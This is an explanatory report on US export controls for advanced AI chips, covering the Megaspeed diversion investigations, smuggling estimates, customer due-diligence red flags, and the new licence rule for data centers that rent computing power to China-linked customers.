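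Such a company could serve a barred customer by sending servers on to China, or by keeping them in a country such as Malaysia and renting out their computing power. Before the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally. Investigators therefore have to find out where the servers went, because a list of Chinese customers would not by itself show that Megaspeed had broken the law.

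The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents, with Singaporean officials, inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead and opened a criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed all this in their joint statement of 17 November 2026, which they said was meant to correct inaccurate reports.

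Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the US interest in Megaspeed on 24 June, the day of the BIS inspection. Police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and impounded her passport. They were looking into servers that companies under investigation had bought and sent through Singapore to Malaysia. To find out whether the servers had gone further, the police needed records from the country that supplied them and from the countries that might have received them.

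Singapore's investigators sought information from Supermicro and found its cooperation limited. On 7 July 2025 Singapore asked the US authorities to help obtain the information, and from September it repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. It says it has received little in response. Supermicro promised full cooperation in March 2026, but with the American investigation, so the two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. Still, by Singapore's account, investigators in the transit country lacked records for more than a year that US authorities could have helped them get.

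In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from returning to Singapore. They did not charge her or investigate her for espionage. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

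Relations between Singapore and the US have since improved. Officials discussed the Megaspeed case in Washington on 12 and 13 November (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the two governments were working on a mechanism to help enforce US chip controls (The Star, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026).

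BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List in a rule it filed on 23 November 2026. They now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred. The listing came 17 months after the inspection. Before the listing, suppliers that refused to deal with Megaspeed did so under their own policies.

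### Megaspeed: what prosecutors allege

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors brought their first public charge directly concerning Megaspeed when they added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the Supermicro case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). They allege that Shao paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who was buying. One of those companies allegedly makes components for Chinese missiles and radar.

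Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the Justice Department and the Associated Press, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Supermicro put Megaspeed on a compliance hold in late February 2025, but prosecutors allege that Liaw kept working with Shao. After Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Supermicro's checks, Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers through a Japanese company and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July, after Nvidia had also stopped sales, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256.

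If each of the 1,000 servers held eight H200s, the order was for 8,000 chips with a combined TPP of about 127 million. That is more than ten times the threshold at which the new rule restricts renting to Chinese customers. Japan is not among the five countries that BIS has since added to its licence requirement, so an order in a Japanese company's name could still look harmless to anyone at Supermicro who did not know the real buyer.

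Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three counts of conspiracy: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle, and to defraud the United States. Shao is a fugitive believed to be in China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Alice Huang, Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in this case. The indictment refers several times to an unnamed "Owner-1" who appears to match Alice Huang's description, but it does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

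Megaspeed denies breaking the law. It says that it complies with US export controls and is conducting an internal inquiry.

### Nvidia's role and the inquiries in Congress

Congress is examining whether Nvidia interfered with the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted department employees directly in August 2025 and asked to meet one of the investigators (*Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia told the employees that Under Secretary Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it could. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance.

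The New York Times gave a longer account from unnamed sources, summarised in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). In that account, the investigators declined the meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, presents the pause as following Nvidia's approach. The pause did come after the approach, but the Times's sources attributed it to a request from the Justice Department, which was running its own criminal inquiry. The public evidence shows that Nvidia sought access to the investigators, but not that it got the investigation stopped.

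Chips can reach barred users through intermediaries in countries where the sale is allowed. A buyer there, sometimes a shell company, orders servers containing the chips, names a false end user, and then re-exports them. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use the servers they bought. Singapore's government said the servers had been sent on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. A seller that checks only its direct customer can miss this kind of diversion, so it also needs to check who will use the chips and where.

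On 1 December, two House committees questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang under oath for 12 hours. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026), he said that as far as he knew Megaspeed had not diverted any chips, that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information, and that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He also said repeatedly that he did not know or could not recall parts of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, called this "willful blindness".

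Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia about the matter. That is compatible with the May 2025 records request, since investigators can request documents without interviewing staff. If the testimony is right, the government had been investigating one of Nvidia's customers for about two years without interviewing anyone at Nvidia.

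The House committees interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to give an interview on 17 December, and Meeks plans further hearings once the Democrats take control in January. Huang has promised to "get to the bottom" of whether Megaspeed and its affiliates diverted chips.

### How many chips are smuggled

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2025 its researchers estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The researchers relied largely on press reports about smuggling networks and individual deals, and had to judge how much of the trade those reports had missed.

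Estimates of total smuggling depend heavily on the share that investigators are assumed to have found. The US prosecutions in the Supermicro, California, Gatekeeper and Tampa cases have a combined value of about $3 billion. If investigators have found half of all smuggling, the total is $6 billion, and if they have found a tenth, it is $30 billion. The cases do not indicate which figure is closer, because successful schemes are not prosecuted.

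Converting dollars into chips adds more uncertainty. At an assumed $40,000 for each chip in a finished server, $3 billion is 75,000 chips, and at $60,000 it is 50,000. The charges cover more than a year, while the CNAS estimate covers only 2024, so its median implies that most smuggling goes undetected. That is plausible, but the prosecutions aren't enough to confirm it. These chip counts could even be higher than the number that reached China, because the $3 billion includes unproven allegations and shipments that agents stopped.

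In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. At $40,000 each, that is 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year if the pace continued. The annual figure falls within the CNAS range. But the $1 billion is a minimum, and it covers one unusual quarter, when new restrictions may have pushed more buyers to the black market.

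Nvidia has disputed that smuggling is a serious problem. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, but defendants in three of the cases above have since pleaded guilty. Nvidia also told the Financial Times that building data centers from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it services and supports only authorised products. Lack of support probably does raise the cost of running smuggled servers, but the buyers in these cases were prepared to pay for them anyway. Patel notes that Nvidia has also said it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. If so, the company's failure to find diversion is weak evidence about how much there is.

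## Checking a customer before chips are shipped

Most of the smuggling schemes that prosecutors describe depended on a supplier accepting a false statement about who would use the chips. The EAR's definition of knowledge largely determines how thoroughly a supplier must check such a statement.

### The knowledge standard

Under the EAR, a person knows a fact if they are sure of it or have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, this standard has been in the EAR since 1996. US anti-bribery law has used the same standard since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents. A server builder that suspects its customer is a front and decides not to ask is in much the same position as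 a company that suspects its agent of bribery and decides not to ask.

BIS has recently begun to rely on the "high probability" part of the definition. In July 2025 an exporter accepted a $140 million penalty, alongside a criminal guilty plea, for violations it had "reason to know" about. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls this the first penalty of its kind.

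Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, a seller can generally take the customer's word if nothing about the sale looks abnormal. If the information it receives contains a red flag, the seller has to inquire into the end use, the end user and the destination, then look at everything again. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. If they don't, the seller should either refuse the order or send BIS all the relevant information, for instance as a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it knew of the violation.

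A firm can't escape this duty by avoiding bad news. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where a product will end up. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the firm's knowledge, so warnings have to reach someone senior enough to stop the sale.

Whether a seller's knowledge matters depends on the rule. Morgan Lewis notes that selling to a party on the Entity List without a licence is a violation whatever the seller knew, and the headquarters test may work the same way. But Morrison Foerster says the new control on data centers that serve Chinese customers depends on what the seller knew at the time of the transaction.

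The remote-access rule also requires more than the older guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence". They must find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau has "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of a customer. The older guidance lets a seller rely on the customer's word only where the EAR contains no express requirement to check, and this looks like such a requirement. A chip exporter should therefore trace ownership on every sale, even without a red flag. The word "any" also covers minority stakes that do not trigger the headquarters test. The rule's summary does not explain what makes due diligence "robust".

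### The May 2025 guidance

BIS published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance adds 11 red flags for the stronger tier of chips, and the servers that hold them, to the general ones in the EAR. These new red flags apply to American customers as well as foreign ones.

| Subject | Red flags |
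|---|---|
| Buying history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022. Or it did, and its orders rose significantly afterwards. |
| Addresses | The customer gives only a home address for a quantity too large for personal use. The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company. The address matches or resembles that of a listed party. The purchaser is in a country where the chips need a licence. |
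| Identity | The company has almost no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language. The named recipient, such as a freight forwarder or bank, has no evident need for many chips. The installation address is unknown, or the seller can't establish where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. |
| Data center | The site can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space. A cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. |

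The two red flags about buying history are little help in telling customers apart. Together they cover every new buyer and every old buyer that has grown, which must describe most of the data center industry since 2022. In practice, they make some inquiry routine for nearly every large order. The red flag about power is more informative, because a fake company can produce paperwork much more easily than it can secure an electricity supply.

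BIS also recommends seven checks for new customers and for cloud providers, especially outside a group of partner countries. The seller should:

1. look at when the customer was incorporated, with particular attention to dates after October 2022;
2. trace its owners to any headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau;
3. ask whether its line of business fits the order;
4. tell it, before doing business, that the chips are subject to the EAR and where they need a licence;
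5. obtain a certification of the end user and end use;
6. obtain a written attestation from the data center;
7. find out whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, and look harder if it can.

This is advice, and BIS says it does not mean to replace certifications that already work. But a seller that ignored a published red flag would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to be suspicious.

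### One order, step by step

Suppose a company formed in Japan eight months ago asks a server builder for 2,000 H100s, in 250 servers, for a site with 1 megawatt of power. The company says it will rent computing time to Japanese start-ups. At $40,000 a chip, the order is worth $80 million. Shipping to Japan does not by itself require a licence, so the server builder has to decide whether anything else about the order does.

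The server builder first identifies the buyer and its ultimate parent. It asks for a business licence and an ownership chart, and compares the chart with company registers. Greenberg Traurig advises sellers to collect headquarters and parent information before shipment. Registers show who legally holds the shares, but that person may hold them for someone else, so it helps to ask who appoints the directors, where the $80 million comes from, and where the managers worked before. BIS treats a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of an Entity List company as a red flag.

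The company's age raises doubts but proves little, since honest cloud companies are also new at first. If its ultimate parent were Chinese, the sale would need a licence, whatever its business plan. If it had only a Chinese minority investor, the server builder would have to ask what control the stake gave that investor. The separate duty to calculate the percentage held by listed owners is suspended, along with the Affiliates Rule, until 10 January 2027.

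The seller next checks the end user and the site. The buyer says it will run the servers itself. BIS suggests getting a written attestation from the data center that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the building can support this type of server. It also recommends a site visit or an independent certified auditor. If the buyer rents space in someone else's building, the seller can check the buyer's claims against the landlord's lease and power records.

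Then there is the power. One megawatt divided among 2,000 chips is 500 watts each, and an H100 can draw about 700 watts before counting the rest of the server. Assume that a server with eight chips draws 10 kilowatts at full load, and that cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent:

250 servers × 10 kW = 2.5 MW

2.5 MW × 1.3 = 3.25 MW

The site has less than a third of the power the order needs. At 13 kilowatts per server, it could run 76 servers, or 608 chips, which leaves 1,392 chips it could not power. Those chips may be going to China, or the buyer may be waiting for a bigger grid connection or may have a second site that it has not mentioned. The server builder could deliver 600 chips now and the rest after inspecting the finished grid upgrade.

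A seller that scrutinises only sites above 10 megawatts will miss many that are covered by the newer control on remote access. BIS set that control's threshold 18 months after it drew the 10-megawatt line, and remote access for Chinese customers now requires a licence above a combined TPP of 12 million. On the same assumptions, the 758 H100s needed to pass that threshold would draw only about 1.2 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site could run about 6,150 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 97 million, roughly eight times the threshold. The buyer's present site falls just short of the threshold, but an upgraded one with all 2,000 chips would far exceed it. So if the buyer gives a good answer about power, the seller has more reason to find out who the tenants will be.

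Payment and delivery details can reveal a buyer other than the named customer. The general red flags in the EAR include cash payment for goods that customers normally finance, vague delivery dates, an odd shipping route and refusal of routine installation. For example, the deposit might come from a Hong Kong company that is not named in the order. The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if that company is prepaying for computing time, the server builder now knows that there will be a Chinese tenant. If the company is the real purchaser, the headquarters test applies.

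The server builder also gets the buyer's commitments in writing. In BIS's suggested certification, the customer names the end user, the installation address, both headquarters and the items with their classifications, and states whether it will use, stock, resell or rent out the chips. It also agrees to follow the EAR and to require later buyers to do the same. A cloud provider also certifies that it will not give Chinese-headquartered companies access to train AI models. Reluctance to sign may be a red flag, although Morgan Lewis points out that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge that US controls apply to them. The firm suggests that each side could instead promise to give the other the accurate information it needs to comply with its own laws.

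A signature can't outweigh contrary evidence, and two of the defendants in Singapore's server fraud case had allegedly given promises of this kind.

| Doubt | What would resolve it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| New company with no buying history | Investment agreements and founders whose records the seller can verify | A business licence alone |
| Unclear ultimate parent | A chart traced to named people and consistent with the source of the money | A signed denial of Chinese ownership |
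| Power for fewer than a third of the chips | A utility contract for at least 3.25 MW with a connection date, then a site visit | A promise that more power is coming |
| Deposit from Hong Kong | The contract behind the payment, and the same checks on the payer | Payment again from a different account |
| Unknown tenants | Named customers, their parents and the amount of computing power each will rent | A general statement that they are start-ups |

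With the information it has now, the server builder should not ship. If the answers remain poor, it can decline the order or apply to BIS for a licence and disclose the facts in the application. Either way, it should keep a dated record of what it asked, what it received and who made the decision, since a later investigation may depend on what it knew when it shipped. It should keep the file for at least the five years in which the government can bring a case. Morgan Lewis recommends a written "high probability" protocol, so that staff apply the same criteria to each customer.

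### Chip makers, server builders, distributors and lenders

The server builder in this example is well placed to do these checks because it configures the machines and often installs them. A chip maker may never meet the end user, but it can require the server builder to name the end user before supplying it with chips. It may also notice when a customer rejected by one server builder places the same order through another.

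A distributor rarely uses the chips itself, so its name on an order usually doesn't identify who will. BIS treats an order with an uncertain final owner as a red flag, particularly for advanced computing items, because suppliers would typically know who that owner is. A distributor buying for a known customer should give that customer's name and address. A distributor buying for stock has to start a new file when it finds a buyer, because it then becomes the exporter or the party making the reexport or transfer.

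General Prohibition Ten bars lenders from financing an item if they know of a violation connected with it. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), written largely with Russia in mind, sets a lower standard for them than for exporters. Banks should check customers against the restricted lists when they take them on and regularly afterwards, and should review past transactions for red flags. BIS does not expect banks to look for red flags in every payment as it happens, but it recommends immediate name checks against certain lists for cross-border payments likely to involve exports.

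A bank should stop dealing with the parties if it finds any of four warning signs and cannot resolve it: a refusal to disclose end users, end uses or ownership; a name resembling one on a restricted list; an address shared with certain listed parties or already flagged by BIS; or a last-minute rerouting of a payment that was due from a country of concern. BIS won't tell a bank whether a borrower has a licence, so the bank should ask the borrower for a copy.

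BIS reasons that exporters generally know more about the goods than banks do. That is true of a bank that only passes on a payment, but a lender providing most of the $80 million would probably study the buyer's owners, power contract and expected tenants first, and could learn more than the server builder knows. Anything the lender learns counts as its knowledge too.

### What private firms can find out

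Many firms would object that they lack the powers for this kind of investigation. A seller can't subpoena bank records, and a careful smuggler can supply a real director, a real office and a working bank account. Morgan Lewis notes that data centers are neither police nor financial institutions, and expects many of their judgments to be wrong. Powers (2026) adds in *Mind the Gap* that BIS is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging with industry less. As a result, firms may have fewer chances to ask about a doubtful customer before they ship.

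Officials are sometimes the first to suspect a customer. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed for months before Nvidia stopped selling to it. Warning Nvidia earlier might have prevented some sales, though the public doesn't know what Nvidia already suspected.

BIS calls industry a "front line of defense", and sellers see things that officials do not. They talk to the customer's engineers, see who pays and can visit the building. Supermicro's checks apparently worked on Megaspeed, and the alleged failure came when an executive bypassed them.

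The objection is most convincing on ownership, because nominees can hide the real owner even from a seller that searches honestly. If liability under the headquarters test is strict, a seller that did everything above would still have no defence, which is harsh. BIS has the better case on physical facts, since a seller can establish whether a site has 3 megawatts of power. But an inspection before shipment only shows that the servers could run there, and someone can move them a week later.

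In the five countries with the new destination requirement, BIS reviews most buyers itself before the chips leave. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for BIS to have better access to US intelligence agencies, which suggests that officials may not always know much more about a buyer than the seller does. In Japan, the server builder must make the first judgment alone, and an $80 million sale gives it a financial incentive to believe the customer.

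## Renting computing power to customers linked to China

A company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. The data center's owner keeps the servers, and the customer sends programs and data over the internet and gets the results back. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that BIS would not have let them buy. The remote-access rule added section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a licence to supply chips to a data center that rents out large amounts of computing power in this way.

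### The gap between buying and renting

The gap dates from a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion. The EAR regulates goods, software and technology, and BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not sending its customer any of these. It reaffirmed the position in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS took a similar view of software hosted on American servers. Remote use by a foreigner did not count as an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

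The opinions became much more important in October 2022, when BIS restricted the chips themselves. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, citing the Financial Times, gives the early example of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. The new controls barred it from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, but it could still rent them through third parties. The headquarters test of 2023 closed only part of the gap. BIS illustrated the test with a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, but a Malaysian or American provider could still buy the same chips and rent them to the same Chinese customers.

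Renting also had practical advantages over smuggling. The customer got working machines with technical support, and nobody had to relabel boxes or deceive inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is uncertain, and BIS gave no figure when it announced the rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had gone to an Indonesian telecoms company for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai AI developer. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers, were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. Neither report shows what share of these companies' computing power came from abroad.

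BIS had already limited this business in May 2025, when it warned that a seller might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider. The warning applied if the seller knew that the provider would train models for parties headquartered in China, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few sellers or cloud providers would know that much about a customer's model.

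### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power some trusted companies could rent to outsiders, but BIS never enforced it. Two other proposals dealt with cloud computing more directly.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule for American companies that rent out servers and storage. The companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The rule would mainly have given the government information, because ordinary customers would not have needed a licence. It would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own servers. The rule was not final when the Biden administration left office a year later.

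The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of items subject to the EAR through the internet or a cloud service. BIS would still have to write the licence requirements. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud providers to need more thorough customer verification and records of individual transactions.

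The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two sponsors from each party for the Senate version, S. 3519. No Senate vote had been reported by early December, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

BIS began to address remote access through individual licences. In its January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register, BIS expects the recipient to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. The November rule, issued before the Senate had acted, extended BIS's efforts on remote access to data centers around the world.

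### What section 744.24 requires

The licence requirement applies to the chips, not directly to the rental contract. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement covers direct and indirect access, so if a Singapore reseller rents 800 H100s and lets a Shanghai developer use them, the data center is serving the developer.

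The control applies in every foreign country, regardless of who owns the building. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the exclusion for the five listed countries depends on monthly reports, and American cloud companies get no similar exclusion from the control.

Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as both tiers of 3A090 chips, computers under 4A090, the related .z products, and associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered, nor is the H20, which falls outside both tiers. The operator of a data center containing only H20s could therefore rent any number of them to Chinese customers without a licence under this section.

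A supplier breaks section 744.24 only if it has knowledge at the time of the transaction. If a data center deceives a careful server builder about its tenants, the builder does not break the rule by delivering. If the builder learns the truth a month later, it will have that knowledge when the next order arrives.

A data center can also need a licence after the chips are installed. Suppose a Thai company buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses some of its business, and offers to rent 800 of the chips to a developer in Beijing. This change of use needs a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to obtain it. The same rule would apply to a company like Megaspeed if it bought servers for one set of customers and later rented them to another.

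There is no de minimis exemption for a US-origin chip built into a foreign machine. According to Morrison Foerster, a company reexporting or transferring the machine cannot use the exemption if there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain. A separate quantity threshold still allows a data center to provide up to 12,000,000 TPP to covered customers without a licence under section 744.24.

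BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Megaspeed now faces on the Entity List, but it gives data center operators little idea of whether BIS will accept a particular Chinese customer.

### Whose computing power counts

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data center. Each has access to 4,749,600 TPP, and together they have 14,248,800. The data center needs a licence if the threshold applies to all covered customers together, but not if it applies to each customer separately.

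BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether computing power is counted for each customer or across customers. It describes the control as covering computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in a covered country, but refers to "companies" when discussing later changes of use and existing services. The word "aggregate" does little to settle this, since it could mean adding up chips or adding up customers. The law firms' summaries also differ, with Wiley using "an entity" and Morrison Foerster using "companies".

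The threshold is better read as applying to all covered customers combined. Morrison Foerster applies it to access at a single data center or across linked ones, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest, which suggests one total for the whole group. BIS also describes the data center as providing significant volumes "to companies". A per-customer limit would let an operator serve any number of Chinese developers, as long as each stayed below the threshold.

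A reasonable argument supports the other reading. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and three companies with 300 chips each cannot train one as easily as a single company with 900. An operator that wants to rely on this argument should get BIS's view in writing first.

Operators also have to decide how to count chips that customers share. Counting the most chips that covered customers can use at one time makes more sense than adding up the contracts, because TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, and sharing chips does not make them faster. If one Chinese company uses 500 H100s during the day and another uses the same 500 at night, adding up the contracts gives 1,000 chips, which is over the threshold, even though the two companies never use more than 500 at once.

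### The arithmetic

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The number of chips at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H100s fall under the threshold and 758 exceed it, by just 656 TPP. The figure is much lower for Nvidia's newer B200. It performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.33

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips under the threshold | Their combined TPP | With one more chip |
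|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 11,984,824 | 12,000,656 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 11,988,000 | 12,024,000 |

Data centers usually install these chips in servers of eight. An operator can rent out at most 94 H100 servers or 41 B200 servers without exceeding the threshold. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would have a combined TPP of at least 80 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

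An operator with more than one site may have to add together the computing power it rents out at each. Suppose a company rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides 6,332,800 TPP, so the company doesn't need a licence under section 744.24 if the sites are separate. If they are "linked data centers", the total is 12,665,600 TPP and the company needs a licence.

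Morrison Foerster describes data centers as linked if a network, which can be purely digital, lets them operate as one, dividing up work and keeping copies of the same data. An ordinary internet connection between two buildings probably isn't enough, since every data center has one. Software that automatically moves a customer's work from Johor to Jakarta when Johor is full looks much more like a link. Many cloud companies design their systems to do this because it keeps a service running when one site fails.

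An operator could separate two sites for Chinese customers and leave them connected for everyone else, but it would need to show that the separation works in practice. If engineers can remove the separation by changing settings, or if it fails during a power outage, BIS could reasonably treat the two sites as one.

### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception lets a Chinese shopping company keep renting chips in Singapore to serve customers there.

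The exception depends on how a company uses the chips, so running a shop or a social network does not qualify all of its work. ByteDance, for example, operates one of the world's best-known recommender systems and also develops large language models. It could use the same rented H100s for either, and switch between them in an afternoon.

Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 400 H100s to a Chinese carmaker, 250 to a reseller serving a Shanghai developer, and 300 to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations. If the retailer's chips are exempt and do not count towards the total, the other 650 provide 10,290,800 TPP and the operator is under the threshold. If the retailer moves 150 of its chips to a customer service chatbot, the total rises to 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP. The operator then needs a licence, even though it is renting out the same number of chips as before.

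A customer's promise is weak protection against this. The operator could put exempt work on separate servers, limit the software those servers can run, or look for usage patterns that resemble training a language model. Each method has limits because customers expect privacy and modern recommender systems can contain large models.

BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers that justify the rule, and a social media company's recommender system helps determine which false stories people see. The exception therefore makes more sense as a way to spare ordinary online business than as a judgment that every recommender system is harmless.

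### What an operator should do before 17 February 2027

Data centers that were already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered customers when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS says they must "obtain" the licence in that time, so an application filed in the second week of February would probably be too late.

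The operator should start with a list of the controlled chips at each site, their TPP and any links between sites. It then needs to identify the headquarters and ultimate parent of every customer and, when the customer is a reseller, of the companies that use the chips. The operator cannot rely on a contract with a company in Singapore to establish this if the programs and payments come from Shenzhen.

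Next, the operator adds up the capacity available to covered customers, counting the most chips they could use at once rather than their average use. A developer that normally runs 300 H100s but has the right to use 900 can exceed the threshold whenever it wants. If the operator leaves out recommender systems, it should record why each one qualifies for exclusion and how it would notice a change.

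An operator above the threshold must either apply for a licence or reduce the service. An operator renting 900 H100s to Chinese customers would have to withdraw at least 143 to get down to 757. It can prepare for both options by applying now and checking whether its contracts allow it to reduce capacity in February. Operators below the threshold need a warning system. They could set an internal limit, for example 700 H100s, and require customers to report a new parent company or a new use before the change takes effect.

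The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed genuine data center operators to keep using chips already in place, but this relief concerned the consequences of its guidance of 31 May 2026. It does not exempt operators from a requirement that BIS created six months later.

Operators can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and could ask how BIS counts customers, links between sites and shared chips. But the rule is already in force, and the licence deadline comes only 29 days after comments close, so it would be unwise to wait for BIS to change anything.

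### Whether the law allows it

Given the 2009 and 2014 opinions, critics can ask how BIS can now restrict the same service by controlling the chips behind it.

BIS responds that it is still controlling the chips. Export rules have long depended on how a buyer will use a product, so a machine tool that needs no licence for a car factory may need one for a missile factory. The EAR also counts a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the item never moves. On this view, an operator that starts renting its chips to a Chinese developer is transferring them to a new use.

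The critics' best evidence is the Remote Access Security Act, because the House had little reason to pass a bill granting BIS this power if BIS already had it. Latham & Watkins write that recent controls have highlighted "what many perceive to be a gap in BIS's authorities". But Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about an existing power, and the Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is meant to clarify the law. The bill would also go further than the rule, since it could cover computers in the United States.

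BIS has a good case when it restricts new shipments to a data center. Its case is weaker when chips already in place gain new customers, because it then depends entirely on the definition of a transfer. It is weakest when neither the chips nor the customers change. If an Indonesian data center received its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, it is hard to find an export, reexport or transfer that needs a licence now. BIS may have seen this problem, because it warns such operators of "future export restrictions" rather than saying they will be breaking the law. An operator that needs more US chips would still have to take the warning seriously.

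A court may never decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual provisions for judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted outside the statute or violated the Constitution. The companies that would gain most from winning also depend on BIS for their licences, which may discourage them from suing.

### Past deployments

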